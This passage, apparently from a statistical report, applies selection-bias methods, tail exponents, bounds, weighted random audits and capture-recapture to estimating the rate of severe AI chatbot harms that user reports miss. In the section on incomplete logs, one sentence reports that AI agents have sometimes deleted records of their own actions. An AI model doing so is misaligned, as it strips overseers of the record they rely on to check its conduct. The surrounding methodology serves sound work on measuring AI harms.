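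A single copula parameter also imposes the same pattern of dependence across the whole distribution, so selection among mild failures determines the correction for severe ones. Distribution regression with selection avoids this by letting the correlation ρ(y) vary with the severity threshold.

The table shows its estimates at a single high threshold. There are 10,000 recorded failures from each button, and 27 of those from the ordinary button are severe.

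| Severe cases recorded with the larger button | Estimated ρ(y) | Estimated share of all failures that are severe |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 37 | −0.2 | 1.0% |
| 44 | −0.3 | 2.0% |
| 54 | −0.4 | About 4% |

With 44 cases, the estimated severe share is 2%. Seven fewer cases would halve the estimate, and ten more would double it. A count of 44 has a standard error of about 7 from chance alone, so the severe share would be very uncertain even with 20,000 recorded failures.

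Testing whether ρ(y) is zero at a high threshold checks for selection in the tail, because failures below the threshold cannot offset those above it. But this test also misses the selection that the quantile tests miss, so the method makes no correction in the case in the first row of the table, no matter how many severe failures users never noticed.

Choosing the threshold in advance also matters here, because an analyst who commits to one threshold can use the ordinary 95% interval. In simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals at 81 thresholds all contained the true values only 64% to 68% of the time. Bands that allowed for searching across thresholds did so 96% to 98% of the time, but they were nearly 50% wider.

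In British data on 258,900 people, Chernozhukov and colleagues could not reject a constant correlation across the wage distribution when they pooled all years. When they let the correlation change over time, they found negative selection at the bottom of the distribution and positive selection at the top for men in the early years.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found negative selection among married women. Arellano and Bonhomme found positive selection in the same group, using data from the same survey up to 2000 and a similar excluded variable. The later years in the first study do not seem to explain the disagreement, because it found that selection among women became more positive over time. Two respectable methods can therefore disagree even about the direction of selection. With AI failures, we might conclude from one method that users under-report severe harm and from the other that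 they over-report it.

*A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* gives a clearer example of selection that varies with the outcome. In British data, people with higher potential wages were less likely to work overtime. This selection was stronger at the top of the wage distribution, where assuming a single correlation would have understated it.

None of this evidence covers the extreme tail. The thresholds in the British study ran from the 0.10 to the 0.90 quantile, and Chernozhukov and colleagues advise leaving out regions with few cases. Estimation error in their simulations grew towards both ends of the distribution.

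### Five severity levels

Arellano and Bonhomme's method needs a continuous measure of severity. On the provider's five-level scale, no level has exactly 99% of failures at or below it, so the comparison in step 2 would fail even with the right copula. A small change in the shifted rank would also leave the estimated quantile unchanged or move it by a whole level.

Distribution regression works with levels as well as amounts, as Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo (2025) point out in *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection and UK Wage Decomposition*. The analyst estimates the share of failures at level 2 or above, at level 3 or above, and so on, then subtracts neighbouring shares to get the share at each level. Because these shares are estimated separately, they can be inconsistent, with more failures at level 5 than at levels 4 and 5 combined. Sorting the estimated shares into descending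 order removes the contradiction, but needing to do so is a sign that the data are too sparse.

Another approach gives every category its own dependence on recording and ignores the order of the categories. Boussim (2025), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias with Categorical Outcomes*, developed it for outcomes such as occupation, and applied it to the type of health provider that people in Côte d'Ivoire first consulted when ill. An AI analyst could use it for types of harm, or for a scale on which users report the middle levels most often. If level k makes up a share π of all failures, its recording rate in this model is

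r(k) = p / (1 − ω · (1 − π) · (1 − p))

where p is the overall recording rate and ω, which runs from −1 to 1, measures the dependence for that level. There is no selection at that level if ω is zero.

This formula cannot describe strong under-reporting of a rare severity level. Even at ω = −1, the recording rate for such a level is about half the average. In the provider's example with selection, 9% of all failures and 3% of severe ones enter the record, but the lowest rate the formula allows for severe failures is 0.09 / (1 + 0.98 × 0.91) = 4.8%. Boussim states that some value of ω fits any combination of probabilities, but none fits this one. The bivariate probit has no such lower limit, so it is the better choice for severity levels.

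### When the top level holds a handful of cases

Distribution regression can give absurd answers when only a few cases are recorded at the top level. Records like the earlier one, with 1,000 failures, contain on average about one severe case from the ordinary button and three from the larger one. About half of them will contain none from the ordinary button and at least one from the larger one.

In the solution Chernozhukov and colleagues derive for this situation, the correlation goes to its limit, meaning that every recorded failure is milder than every unrecorded one. Since the larger button records 15% of failures, the method would estimate that about 85% of all failures are severe. If neither record contains a severe case, the data are consistent with any severe share from zero to 85%.

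The analyst can avoid this by using the correlation estimated at a lower cutoff with more cases, such as level 3 or above. If ρ(y) is −0.3 at that cutoff and the same value holds at the top one, four severe cases in 1,000 imply a true share of about 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4%. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from having so few severe cases. It does not allow for error in the correlation, or for the possibility that the most severe failures go unreported for reasons that don't apply to milder ones, such as the user's death.

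A handful of cases is also too few for separate estimates by topic or language. Pooling levels 4 and 5 gives more cases but can hide gaps at level 5, as in the hospital example.

### Checking the corrected distribution

The analyst should first refit the model with copulas that behave differently in the upper tail. The copulas in this table all have a rank correlation of about 0.29, and the recording rate is 5%. The *Gumbel copula* is another common one-parameter family.

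| Copula | Recorded rank of the true 0.99 quantile | Recorded failures above it, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.9900 | 100 |
| Frank | 0.9962 | 38 |
| Gumbel | 0.9979 | 21 |
| Gaussian | 0.9989 | 11 |

Under the Frank copula, the recording rate for the very worst failures levels off at 1.9%. Under the other two, it falls towards zero, and it falls faster under the Gaussian. The corrected 0.99 quantile is therefore either the 38th most severe case in the record or the 11th, and the deciles used in step 2 give little indication of which. The choice matters little if those two cases are similarly severe, but if one did ten times the harm of the other, the analyst should report both figures. More flexible *Bernstein copulas* can approximate any dependence, but Pereda-Fernández warns that they are not well suited to extreme tails.

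Refitting with another excluded variable tests a different assumption. Pereda-Fernández (2023) notes in *Decomposition of Differences in Distribution under Sample Selection* that the propensity score depends on the excluded variable, so different variables can give different results. A provider with three randomised groups (no prompt, a prompt, and a prompt with a reminder) can estimate the severe share from each pair of groups. If the three estimates differ by more than chance explains, some assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because prompts and reminders both act on people who have already noticed the harm.

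The most informative check uses failures the provider found without relying on reports. Bollinger and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for earnings, though only up to the 0.90 quantile. Suppose 0.4% of the provider's recorded failures are severe and the corrected estimate is 2%. Among 1,000 failures found in a random sample of the log, about 20 should be severe if the correction is right, and about 4 if the recorded failures were representative.

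## Estimating harms more extreme than the record covers

A random sample of 1,000 failures is large enough to check whether 2% of failures are severe, but it will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million failure, and neither will most records. To estimate how often such harms happen, the analyst has to extrapolate from smaller ones, which can turn a modest amount of selection into a very large error.

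### What a tail exponent does

In many kinds of data, the share of cases above a size y falls roughly as a power of y:

Pr(Y > y) ≈ C · y^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller α means extreme cases are more common. The formula needs severity to be measured as an amount, such as dollars lost. It is not much use with severity levels like those in MIT's *incident overview*, because nothing can exceed the top level.

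Suppose 10,000 failures a month each cost at least $100, and α is 1.5. Losses then become about 32 times rarer with every tenfold increase in size. About 316 failures a month cost more than $1,000, and 10 cost more than $10,000. A loss above $1 million happens about once in eight years. An analyst with one year of data has probably never seen such a loss but can estimate its frequency from the smaller ones.

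The usual estimator of α, the Hill estimator, uses only the losses above some threshold u. It is the number of these losses, k, divided by the sum of ln(Y/u) over them. Its standard error is about α/√k, so an estimate of 1.5 from 100 losses above $1,000 has a standard error of 0.15. Even without selection, this small error makes the extrapolated frequency of losses above $1 million uncertain by a factor of seven or eight in either direction.

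### How selection changes the exponent

Suppose the provider records 900 of the 10,000 failures each month. The analyst assumes no selection and scales the record up to 10,000 failures. The true interval between million-dollar losses is eight years in every row of this table.

| Recording rate | Exponent in the record | Estimated interval between million-dollar losses |
|---|---|---|
| 9% at every size | 1.5 | 8 years |
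| 3% above $1,000, about 9% below | 1.5 | 25 years |
| Falls by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in loss | 2.0 | 833 years |

If the recording rate settles at a constant for large losses, as in the second row, the analyst estimates the exponent correctly and gets only the level wrong. The provider records a third as many large losses as the analyst assumes, so the estimated interval is three times too long.

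In the third row, the recording rate keeps falling in proportion to y^(−β), with β = 0.5. The density of all losses is proportional to y^(−α−1). Multiplying the two shows that the density of recorded losses is proportional to y^(−(α+β)−1), so the tail exponent in the record is α + β.

No amount of recorded data can separate α from β. An exponent of 2.0 in the recorded data could mean that α is 2 and the recording rate is constant, or that α is 1 and the recording rate falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in loss. A randomised report button doesn't help if it multiplies every failure's chance of being recorded by the same factor. The analyst can only show how the estimate changes with β, or use another source to measure recording rates at different severities.

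β can also be negative, for instance if journalists cover larger losses more often. The recorded tail then looks too heavy. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no recording rate exceeds 100%.

A gap at the very top may be easier to detect. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, studied data from a social network and found that the Hill estimate rose smoothly as they included more of the largest values. They developed a way to use such patterns to estimate how many extreme values are missing. This could help if companies kept all their largest losses confidential. But when the recording rate falls gradually as a power of y, the record follows another power law, so there is no unusual pattern to find.

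### When the dependence is normal

Heckman's joint normality assumption leads to a similar result, even if the analyst applies it only to the ranks and lets severity itself follow a power law. A negative ρ still means that severe failures are less likely to enter the record, but ρ now applies to severity converted to a normal scale.

1. Replace each severity y with the value x that has the same rank on the standard normal curve, so that 1 − Φ(x) = Pr(Y > y).
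2. For large x, the normal tail 1 − Φ(x) is approximately φ(x)/x. It therefore falls like e^(−x²/2), apart from factors that change much more slowly. Setting this equal to y^(−α) gives x² ≈ 2α · ln y.
3. The chance of being recorded is Φ((a + ρx)/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(a) is the overall recording rate. When ρ is negative, this is also a normal tail, and it falls like e^(−ρ²x²/(2(1 − ρ²))).
4. Substituting x² from step 2 gives a recording rate that falls like y^(−β), with β = αρ²/(1 − ρ²). The exponent in the record is therefore

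α + β = α / (1 − ρ²)

With α = 1.5 and ρ = −0.5, the exponent in the record is 1.5/0.75 = 2.0. The slower factors can make the tail look even thinner. For losses between 10 and 1,000 times the smallest, the apparent exponent is about 2.1 if the provider records half of all failures and about 2.5 if it records 5%.

The change matters because a power law has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 2. With α = 1.5, the average loss is finite but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation calculated from all losses would keep growing as data accumulated, and the usual confidence interval for the average would be unreliable. An exponent of 2.0 is on the boundary, so with a slightly stronger correlation or a sparse record, the recorded losses have a finite variance although the true losses do not. An insurer that relied on that variance would hold too little in reserve.

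### Comparing groups at the top of the distribution

Economists have a method for analysing the top of a selected record that needs no excluded variable. D’Haultfoeuille and Maurel (2009), in *Another Look at the Identification at Infinity of Sample Selection Models*, reasoned that if the outcome itself strongly affects selection, other characteristics should stop mattering when the outcome is extreme. In the present notation, they assume that as y grows,

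Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, X = x) → h

where h is a positive number that is the same for every x. The recording rate must therefore settle at a constant, and at the same constant for every topic, language and type of user.

D'Haultfœuille, Maurel and Zhang (2017), in *Extremal Quantile Regressions for Selection Models and the Black-White Wage Gap*, turned this idea into an estimator. The analyst sets every unrecorded case to zero and runs a quantile regression near the top of the resulting data. The characteristic of interest must shift every quantile by the same amount, but the effects of other characteristics may vary across quantiles.

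Suppose payment tasks and text editing each had 10,000 failures, and the provider records half of all very large losses in both. The 100th largest recorded loss is $20,000 for payments and $5,000 for editing. About 200 failures of each kind exceeded these amounts, so the two figures are at the same latent rank, 0.98. The analyst can conclude that payment failures cost four times as much at this rank, without knowing h.

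The analyst still doesn't know that the rank is 0.98, because that depends on h. D'Haultfoeuille and Maurel note that the overall level of the outcome is generally not identified. The method can therefore show which failures are worse and by how much, but not how often a million-dollar loss occurs.

The method also needs many cases. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) showed, for data without selection, that estimates follow a normal curve only if many cases lie beyond the chosen quantile. In simulations with 2,000 cases, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues counted unrecorded cases as zeros and used roughly the top 23%. Their average error was 0.004 for a true effect of 0.2, compared with 0.083 for an ordinary regression that ignored selection. A provider that records 9% of its failures couldn't use the top 23%, because most of those values would be filled-in zeros. It would have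 to use a much smaller top share and would need a correspondingly larger log.

A specification test compares the estimate at the chosen quantile with one at a much higher quantile, which has a fifth as many cases above it. If the assumptions hold, the two estimates should be similar. In simulations where the characteristic strongly affected both the level and the spread of the outcome, a test at the 5% significance level detected the problem 90% of the time with 2,000 cases but 27% of the time with 250.

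### The wage gap between black and white men

D'Haultfœuille and colleagues applied the method to 1,674 young American men, 95% of whom had worked in 1990 or 1991. Black men were less likely to have worked than white men. If men without jobs tended to have low potential wages, comparing only those with jobs would understate the wage gap.

After adjustment for age, ethnicity and a test score, the gap among men with jobs was 7.1%. An earlier method, which assumed that every man without a job had a potential wage below the median for similar men, gave 13.5%. The new method gave 10.6%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and the specification test did not reject (p = 0.238). The new method makes a weaker assumption, since it allows some men without jobs to have fairly high potential wages. But its standard error is too large to tell the three estimates apart with confidence.

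The method gave much more stable estimates than Heckman's two-step method did without an excluded variable. In *Estimating Selection Models without Instrument with Stata*, D'Haultfoeuille, Maurel and colleagues (2019) compared the two on a narrower sample from the same generation and on a younger one. The new method put the gaps at 11.9% and 15.9%, with standard errors of about 4 points. Heckman's put them at 24.2% and −21.2%, with standard errors of 48 and 68 points.

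### Would the assumption hold for AI failures?

Very severe AI failures may be hard to hide. A death can lead to an inquest or a lawsuit, and a company that loses millions will probably look for the cause. If all such failures were about equally likely to enter the record, whatever their topic, the method could compare their severity across topics.

Other severe failures may go unrecorded because the victim never blames the chatbot or because two companies settle a large loss confidentially. The recording rate for extreme failures could therefore approach zero, or differ between groups, as it did for serious falls in US nursing homes.

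Negative normal dependence violates the assumption because the recording rate falls to zero as severity increases. D'Haultfoeuille and Maurel point out that the analyst can then apply the method to the smallest outcomes, but that would not help someone studying severe harm. Positive normal dependence satisfies the assumption, so the method works better when severe failures are over-represented in the record than when they are missing from it.

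The specification test can also miss errors when losses follow a power law. Suppose the provider records 50% of extreme payment losses but only 10% of extreme editing losses, and α is 1.5. Payment failures would then look 5^(1/1.5) = 2.9 times worse than they are, relative to editing failures. This error is the same at every high quantile, so the test, which checks for differences between quantiles, would not detect it. The *Supplement to “Extremal Quantile Regressions for Selection Models”* (2017) contains a similar example, in which the estimate combines the true effect with the effect on recording. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal instead, this kind of error shrinks toward zero further into the tail.

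The same problem arises if the recording rate for both topics falls in proportion to y^(−0.5). A true ratio of 4 between payment and editing losses would appear as about 2.8 at every high quantile, and the test would again detect no problem.

### Heavy-tailed models of AI harm

Several recent models of AI risk include a heavy tail without estimating it from recorded AI losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability of extreme failure. Experts can choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as data on AI systems arrive. If those data under-represent severe failures, the revisions will make the tail too light.

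Other papers use data from neighbouring fields. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too few recorded AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to occur together, and suggests using cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 10,037 public cyber incidents to check what kinds of loss its scenarios should cover, but does not treat the frequencies of those incidents as rates for AI agents. Both approaches avoid selection in AI records, but the records they borrow may have selection problems of their own.

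Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fit a power law to insurance data on cyber incidents in general. They used a language model to group claims from 2020 to 2024 into more than 150 events, each with at least two victims. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, because insurance limits and deductibles obscured the full losses. They estimated a tail exponent of 0.74, which means events become about 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

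They estimated that an event 100 times larger than the largest in the data would occur every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation across their resampled fits was 621 years. They kept the pure power law to study the worst case, although two distributions with thinner tails fitted about equally well. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average size, so any forecast of average losses would need an upper limit on event size.

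Selection may have affected this exponent less than it would affect one estimated from chatbot complaints. A small cyber event could easily affect only one insured company and drop out of the data, but an event with thousands of victims would almost certainly appear. If the share of victims who make a claim doesn't depend on the size of the event, the exponent for very large events should be about right. The exponent for dollar losses could still be different.

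*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the worst AI losses are growing, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed but does not estimate an exponent. The largest loss can also grow just because there are more failures, even if the severity distribution stays the same. The paper's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With α = 1.5, four times as many failures would typically make the largest loss 2.5 times as large.

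Researchers can avoid relying on reports by sampling cases themselves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a model's responses to a limited set of test queries to forecast its behaviour over far more queries in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and tests them on the rest. Both forecast how likely a harmful response is, not how much harm it would do.

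Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the severity of errors by 21 language models on 10,000 factual questions, using a scale from 0 to 4. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model, and Wang notes that a scale with a maximum cannot support claims about an unlimited tail. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models better than chance, but they were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21. Errors of every severity were more common on hard questions, and this could not be inferred from the easy ones. An analyst who extrapolates from everyday use to high-stakes work could underestimate severe failures for the same reason, even with a complete record of everyday failures.

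## Bounds and random audits

An analyst who doubts the copula, the power law and the excluded variable can still calculate a range from the record without them. For the most severe failures, that range usually has no upper limit, but a random audit of the log can supply one.

### The worst case for a quantile

The economist Charles Manski worked out how far the missing cases could move a quantile. If a share p of failures enters the record, the latent quantile at rank τ lies between the recorded quantiles at ranks

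max((τ + p − 1)/p, 0) and min(τ/p, 1)

The lower end is correct if every unrecorded failure is milder than every recorded one, and the upper end is correct if every unrecorded failure is more severe.

With 10,000 failures and τ = 0.99, 100 failures lie above the quantile. If p = 0.05, the record contains 500 of the 10,000. If the 9,500 missing failures are all mild, the worst 100 overall are the worst 100 of the recorded 500, and the lower bound is the recorded 0.8 quantile. If the missing failures are all worse than the recorded ones, the only upper bound is the largest possible harm.

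Recording more failures soon raises the lower bound, but the provider gets an upper bound only when fewer than 1% of failures are missing. With p = 0.95, the lower bound is the recorded 0.989 quantile, but there is still no upper bound because the 500 missing failures could include all of the worst 100. With p = 0.995, the true 0.99 quantile lies between the recorded 0.990 and 0.995 quantiles.

*Inference for Best Linear Approximations to Set Identified Functions* (Chandrasekhar, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2012) notes that such bounds are more informative for central quantiles than for extreme ones, and that the lower and upper bounds on a quantile cannot both be informative if less than half of the cases are recorded. An excluded variable helps because the analyst can take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across the groups it defines. In the Heckman example with two report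 buttons, the lower bound on the 0.99 quantile is 0.19 standard deviations above the mean with the ordinary button and 0.98 with the larger one. The quantile's true value is 2.33, and neither button gives an upper bound.

Even with far better data, the bounds can leave a basic question open. Among employed Americans, the log wage gap between men and women narrowed from 0.419 to 0.256 between the late 1970s and the late 1990s. An earlier study using Heckman's correction found hardly any narrowing, from 0.379 to 0.358. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated bounds without assuming a particular form of selection and could not rule out a narrowing. They think the data may not be able to settle the question without strong assumptions.

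### Limiting how strong selection can be

The analyst can narrow the range by assuming that recorded and missing failures are not too different. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one such assumption, which the economists Kline and Santos proposed. Under this assumption, the share of failures below any given severity differs by at most k between recorded and missing cases. The latent quantile then lies between the recorded quantiles at ranks τ − (1 − p)k and τ + (1 − p)k.

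This approach works well near the median but badly in the tail. With p = 0.05 and τ = 0.99, there is no upper bound once k exceeds about one percentage point. Few analysts could defend so tight a limit on k, and a one-point difference is very large when the tail contains only 1% of failures.

A limit on the ratio of recording rates suits severe failures better. Suppose severe failures are between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely to enter the record as other failures. Then the odds that a failure is severe, among all failures, are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the record. The table applies these bounds to the provider's record with selection, in which 6 of 900 failures are severe.

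| Limit on the ratio of recording rates (Γ) | Possible share of severe failures |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.67% |
| 2 | 0.33% to 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.13% to 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.07% to 6.3% |
| No limit | 0.06% to 91% |

The true share is 2%, and the true ratio of recording rates is about 3. If a ratio of 5 holds at every severity threshold, the recorded 0.998 quantile is also an upper bound on the true 0.99 quantile. In a record of 900 cases, this bound is roughly the second most severe case, so it is finite but very imprecise.

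The record does not determine Γ. Among the men in the earnings survey, the ratio between the top 1% and everyone else was about 1.2. In the example where users notice a fifth of severe failures, it is 5. The analyst can instead start from a decision and find the ratio that would change it. If the provider would change its product once more than 1% of failures were severe, a ratio of 1.5 is enough to pass that threshold. To justify leaving the product unchanged, someone would have to argue that severe failures are reported at more than two-thirds the rate of other failures.

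Work on AI risk has begun to use bounds of this kind. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 7,200 logged runs of an AI agent to predict how often it would do harm under a new safety rule. The log could not show what the agent would have done in runs where the rule changed its course. Assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for those runs put the rate of harm between 10.0% and 45.1%. That range was too wide to support a decision, but calculating it identified which runs were worth resolving. Rerunning only those cases gave a rate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% found in a live test.

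Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest Manski's bounds as a check on selection in the AI Incident Database but don't calculate any. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. That share is close to one for chatbot harms, so an analyst would probably learn little from calculating them for chatbots.

### Auditing a random sample

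A provider can avoid the problem by drawing conversations from the log with known probabilities and having reviewers assess each one for harm. Selection into this *audit sample* then doesn't depend on whether a user noticed the harm, felt ashamed or found the report button.

The obstacle is the number of reviews that random audits need. If a harm occurs in a share q of conversations, n reviews find nq cases on average. To expect ten cases of a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, an auditor would have to review a million. At five minutes each, that is more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Even ten cases would give the rate only to within a factor of about two.

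An audit that finds no cases still puts an upper limit on their rate, q. The chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on q is about 3/n.

| True rate of the harm | Reviews for ten expected cases | Reviews without a case needed to rule out a rate this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
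| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |

The middle row is the rate of severe failures in the provider's example. If the provider reviewed 1,000 conversations and found no severe failures, a month of one million conversations could still contain 3,000 of them.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers test models directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also estimates that studying a 1-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour this rare would turn up about 500 times. This was practical because the model was small, the responses were short and a simple text search could recognise the behaviour. Text search would not work for failures such as a conversation that led someone to lose their savings.

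### Reviewing the suspicious cases more often

A classifier can reduce the amount of reviewing needed if the provider uses it only to set each conversation's chance of being reviewed, not to decide what counts as harm. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to 10,000 of the month's million conversations, and these include 180 of the 200 severe failures. The provider reviews 5,000 conversations with high scores and 5,000 with low ones.

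| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Severe failures | 180 | 20 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 0.5% |
| Weight of each reviewed case | 2 | 198 |
| Severe failures found, on average | 90 | 0.1 |

Each case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of review, so the weighted total is right on average even if the classifier is poor. Its standard error is about 64 severe failures, compared with 141 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 46,000 reviews to reach the same standard error.

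But a single case can more than double the estimate. In about nine audits out of ten, reviewers find no severe failure with a low score, and the estimate is close to 180. In most of the others they find one, which counts as 198 and raises the estimate to about 380. Discarding that case as an outlier would bias the estimate downwards, because such cases are the only evidence of what the classifier misses.

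Finding no severe failures among the 5,000 low-scoring conversations is more common, but it can mislead too. The 95% upper limit is then 0.06%, or nearly 600 severe failures among the 990,000, and the analyst should report that limit alongside the estimate of 180. The provider could also move some reviews from high-scoring conversations to low-scoring ones. The best split in this example is about 2,300 high-scoring and 7,700 low-scoring conversations, which lowers the standard error to 56. Every conversation must have some chance of review, whatever the split.

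### An audit that runs every day

Pinterest has used this design in production for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Each day, Pinterest draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item according to its chance of selection.

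| Policy area | Labels per day | Smallest weekly change detected 80% of the time | Increase in violations found, compared with sampling by views alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | 6.0 times |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | 11.4 times |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | 10.8 times |

The changes are relative to each area's average. Area C needs the fewest labels because the areas differ in how common violations are and how good the risk scores are. Across policies, the estimated share of violating views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so an analyst could not have learned the same thing from the reports.

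Dobi and colleagues also used a simulation to test how heavily sampling should rely on the risk score. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling in proportion to its fourth power produced an interval 2.9 times wider than the narrowed one, because a few items with huge weights dominated the estimate. In production, they flag estimates that depend on a few such items and send those items to experts.

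A provider studying severe AI failures should expect much less precision. If cases are weighted equally, detecting a 6% week-to-week change takes about 4,400 violations each week. An audit that finds an average of ten severe failures a month would reliably detect a rise only if the average reached about 26 a month.

False alarms are a problem here too. At the provider's rate of 1 severe failure in 5,000 conversations, a language model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would produce five false alarms for each real case. Dobi and colleagues give a correction formula, but it requires a very accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. Having people recheck everything the model rates as severe is simpler, and in an audit of 50,000 conversations they would have only about 60 to recheck.

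### What an audit adds to the selection methods

An audit records every case in a randomly chosen sample, as *identification at infinity* requires. At p = 1, both of Manski's ranks equal τ, so the range shrinks to a single quantile. For Arellano and Bonhomme's method, the analyst can estimate how ranks shift by comparing the audit with the user reports, instead of assuming a copula.

An audit too small to do this at every severity can still help to choose between copulas. In the earlier comparison with 10,000 recorded failures, the true 0.99 quantile was the 38th most severe case under a Frank copula and the 11th under a Gaussian one. Out of 1,000 audited failures, about 10 should be worse than the 38th case if the Frank copula is right, and about 26 if the Gaussian is right. An audit of that size would usually distinguish the two.

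The audit also helps the provider estimate severe failures from later user reports. Suppose the provider audits 100,000 of its million conversations and finds 20 severe failures, which implies about 200 that month. Users reported 6, so there were about 33 severe failures for each one reported. If users report 9 the next month, the provider can estimate 300 without a new audit. The estimate is rough because the counts are small, and it holds only as long as users' reporting habits stay the same. The provider would need another audit after adding a new report button or gaining a new group of users.

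### Harms that an audit misses

An audit can only record failures in conversations that are still in the log. Some users delete their conversations, and providers discard others after a set period. Manski's bounds apply to these missing conversations too, so if more than 1% of failures are missing from the log, even a perfect review of the rest gives no upper bound on the 0.99 quantile. Sampling conversations soon after they happen, where privacy rules allow it, reduces this loss.

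A provider may not know that its logs are missing entries. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that the usual security measures can prove that nobody altered a log, but not that it is complete. Ordinary software faults lose entries, and AI agents have sometimes deleted records of their own actions.

The log also leaves out harm that happens after the conversation or to other people. The provider could contact a random sample of users a month later and ask what happened. Some won't answer, and those the chatbot harmed most may be the least willing or able to, so the survey has the same selection problem. But the provider chose the sample, so it knows how many people didn't answer and can calculate bounds.

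Rechecking severe ratings removes false alarms but doesn't recover severe failures that the first reviewer mistook for harmless. A provider can estimate how many severe failures its reviewers missed by having two people review the same conversations separately. Suppose the first finds 16 severe failures, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 16, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of all severe failures, there are 20 in total. Together the reviewers found 19, so both missed one.

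### Estimating missing cases from overlap

This method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many of the next catch have marks. With two lists of n₁ and n₂ cases, of which m are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Capture-recapture estimation appeals to analysts who have only public databases, because it doesn't need a log. If one database held 1,000 incidents, another held 800, and 200 were in both, the estimated total would be 4,000 incidents. But the formula assumes that an incident in one database is no more or less likely to be in the other.

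AI incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media. Suppose there were 40,000 incidents and the press covered 4,000 of them. If one database included a quarter of the covered incidents and the other a fifth, independently, they would hold 1,000 and 800, with 200 in common. The estimate would be 1,000 × 800 / 200 = 4,000, which is correct for incidents the press covered but only a tenth of all incidents. Adding more databases that draw on the same news would not correct the underestimate.

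The best-documented dispute over this bias concerns killings by US police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used two databases to estimate that there were about 7,427 in 2003–2009 and 2011. Ball and Lum objected in *How many police homicides in the US?* that this figure is too low if deaths on one list are more likely than other deaths to be on the second. Their organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that it has usually found substantial dependence of this kind in its work on deaths in conflicts. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that lists of homicides tend to over-represent well-known victims and killings in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Allmendinger and colleagues note that AI incident databases also over-represent some cases, namely those involving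 large, English-speaking companies.

Severity can create the same bias. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. Suppose there are 100 severe incidents, each with a 50% chance of entering each database, and 3,900 mild ones with a 10% chance. Each database then holds 440 incidents, with 64 in common, and the estimated total is 3,025 instead of 4,000. Estimating severe and mild incidents separately would give the correct totals of 100 and 3,900, but would still miss incidents of any severity that the press ignored.

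Matching errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The OECD's monitor sometimes records a story about a general pattern as an incident, and the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title, as Mengesha and colleagues note. If an analyst recognised only 100 of the 200 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 8,000. Errors in opposite directions could therefore cancel out and produce a plausible number by chance.

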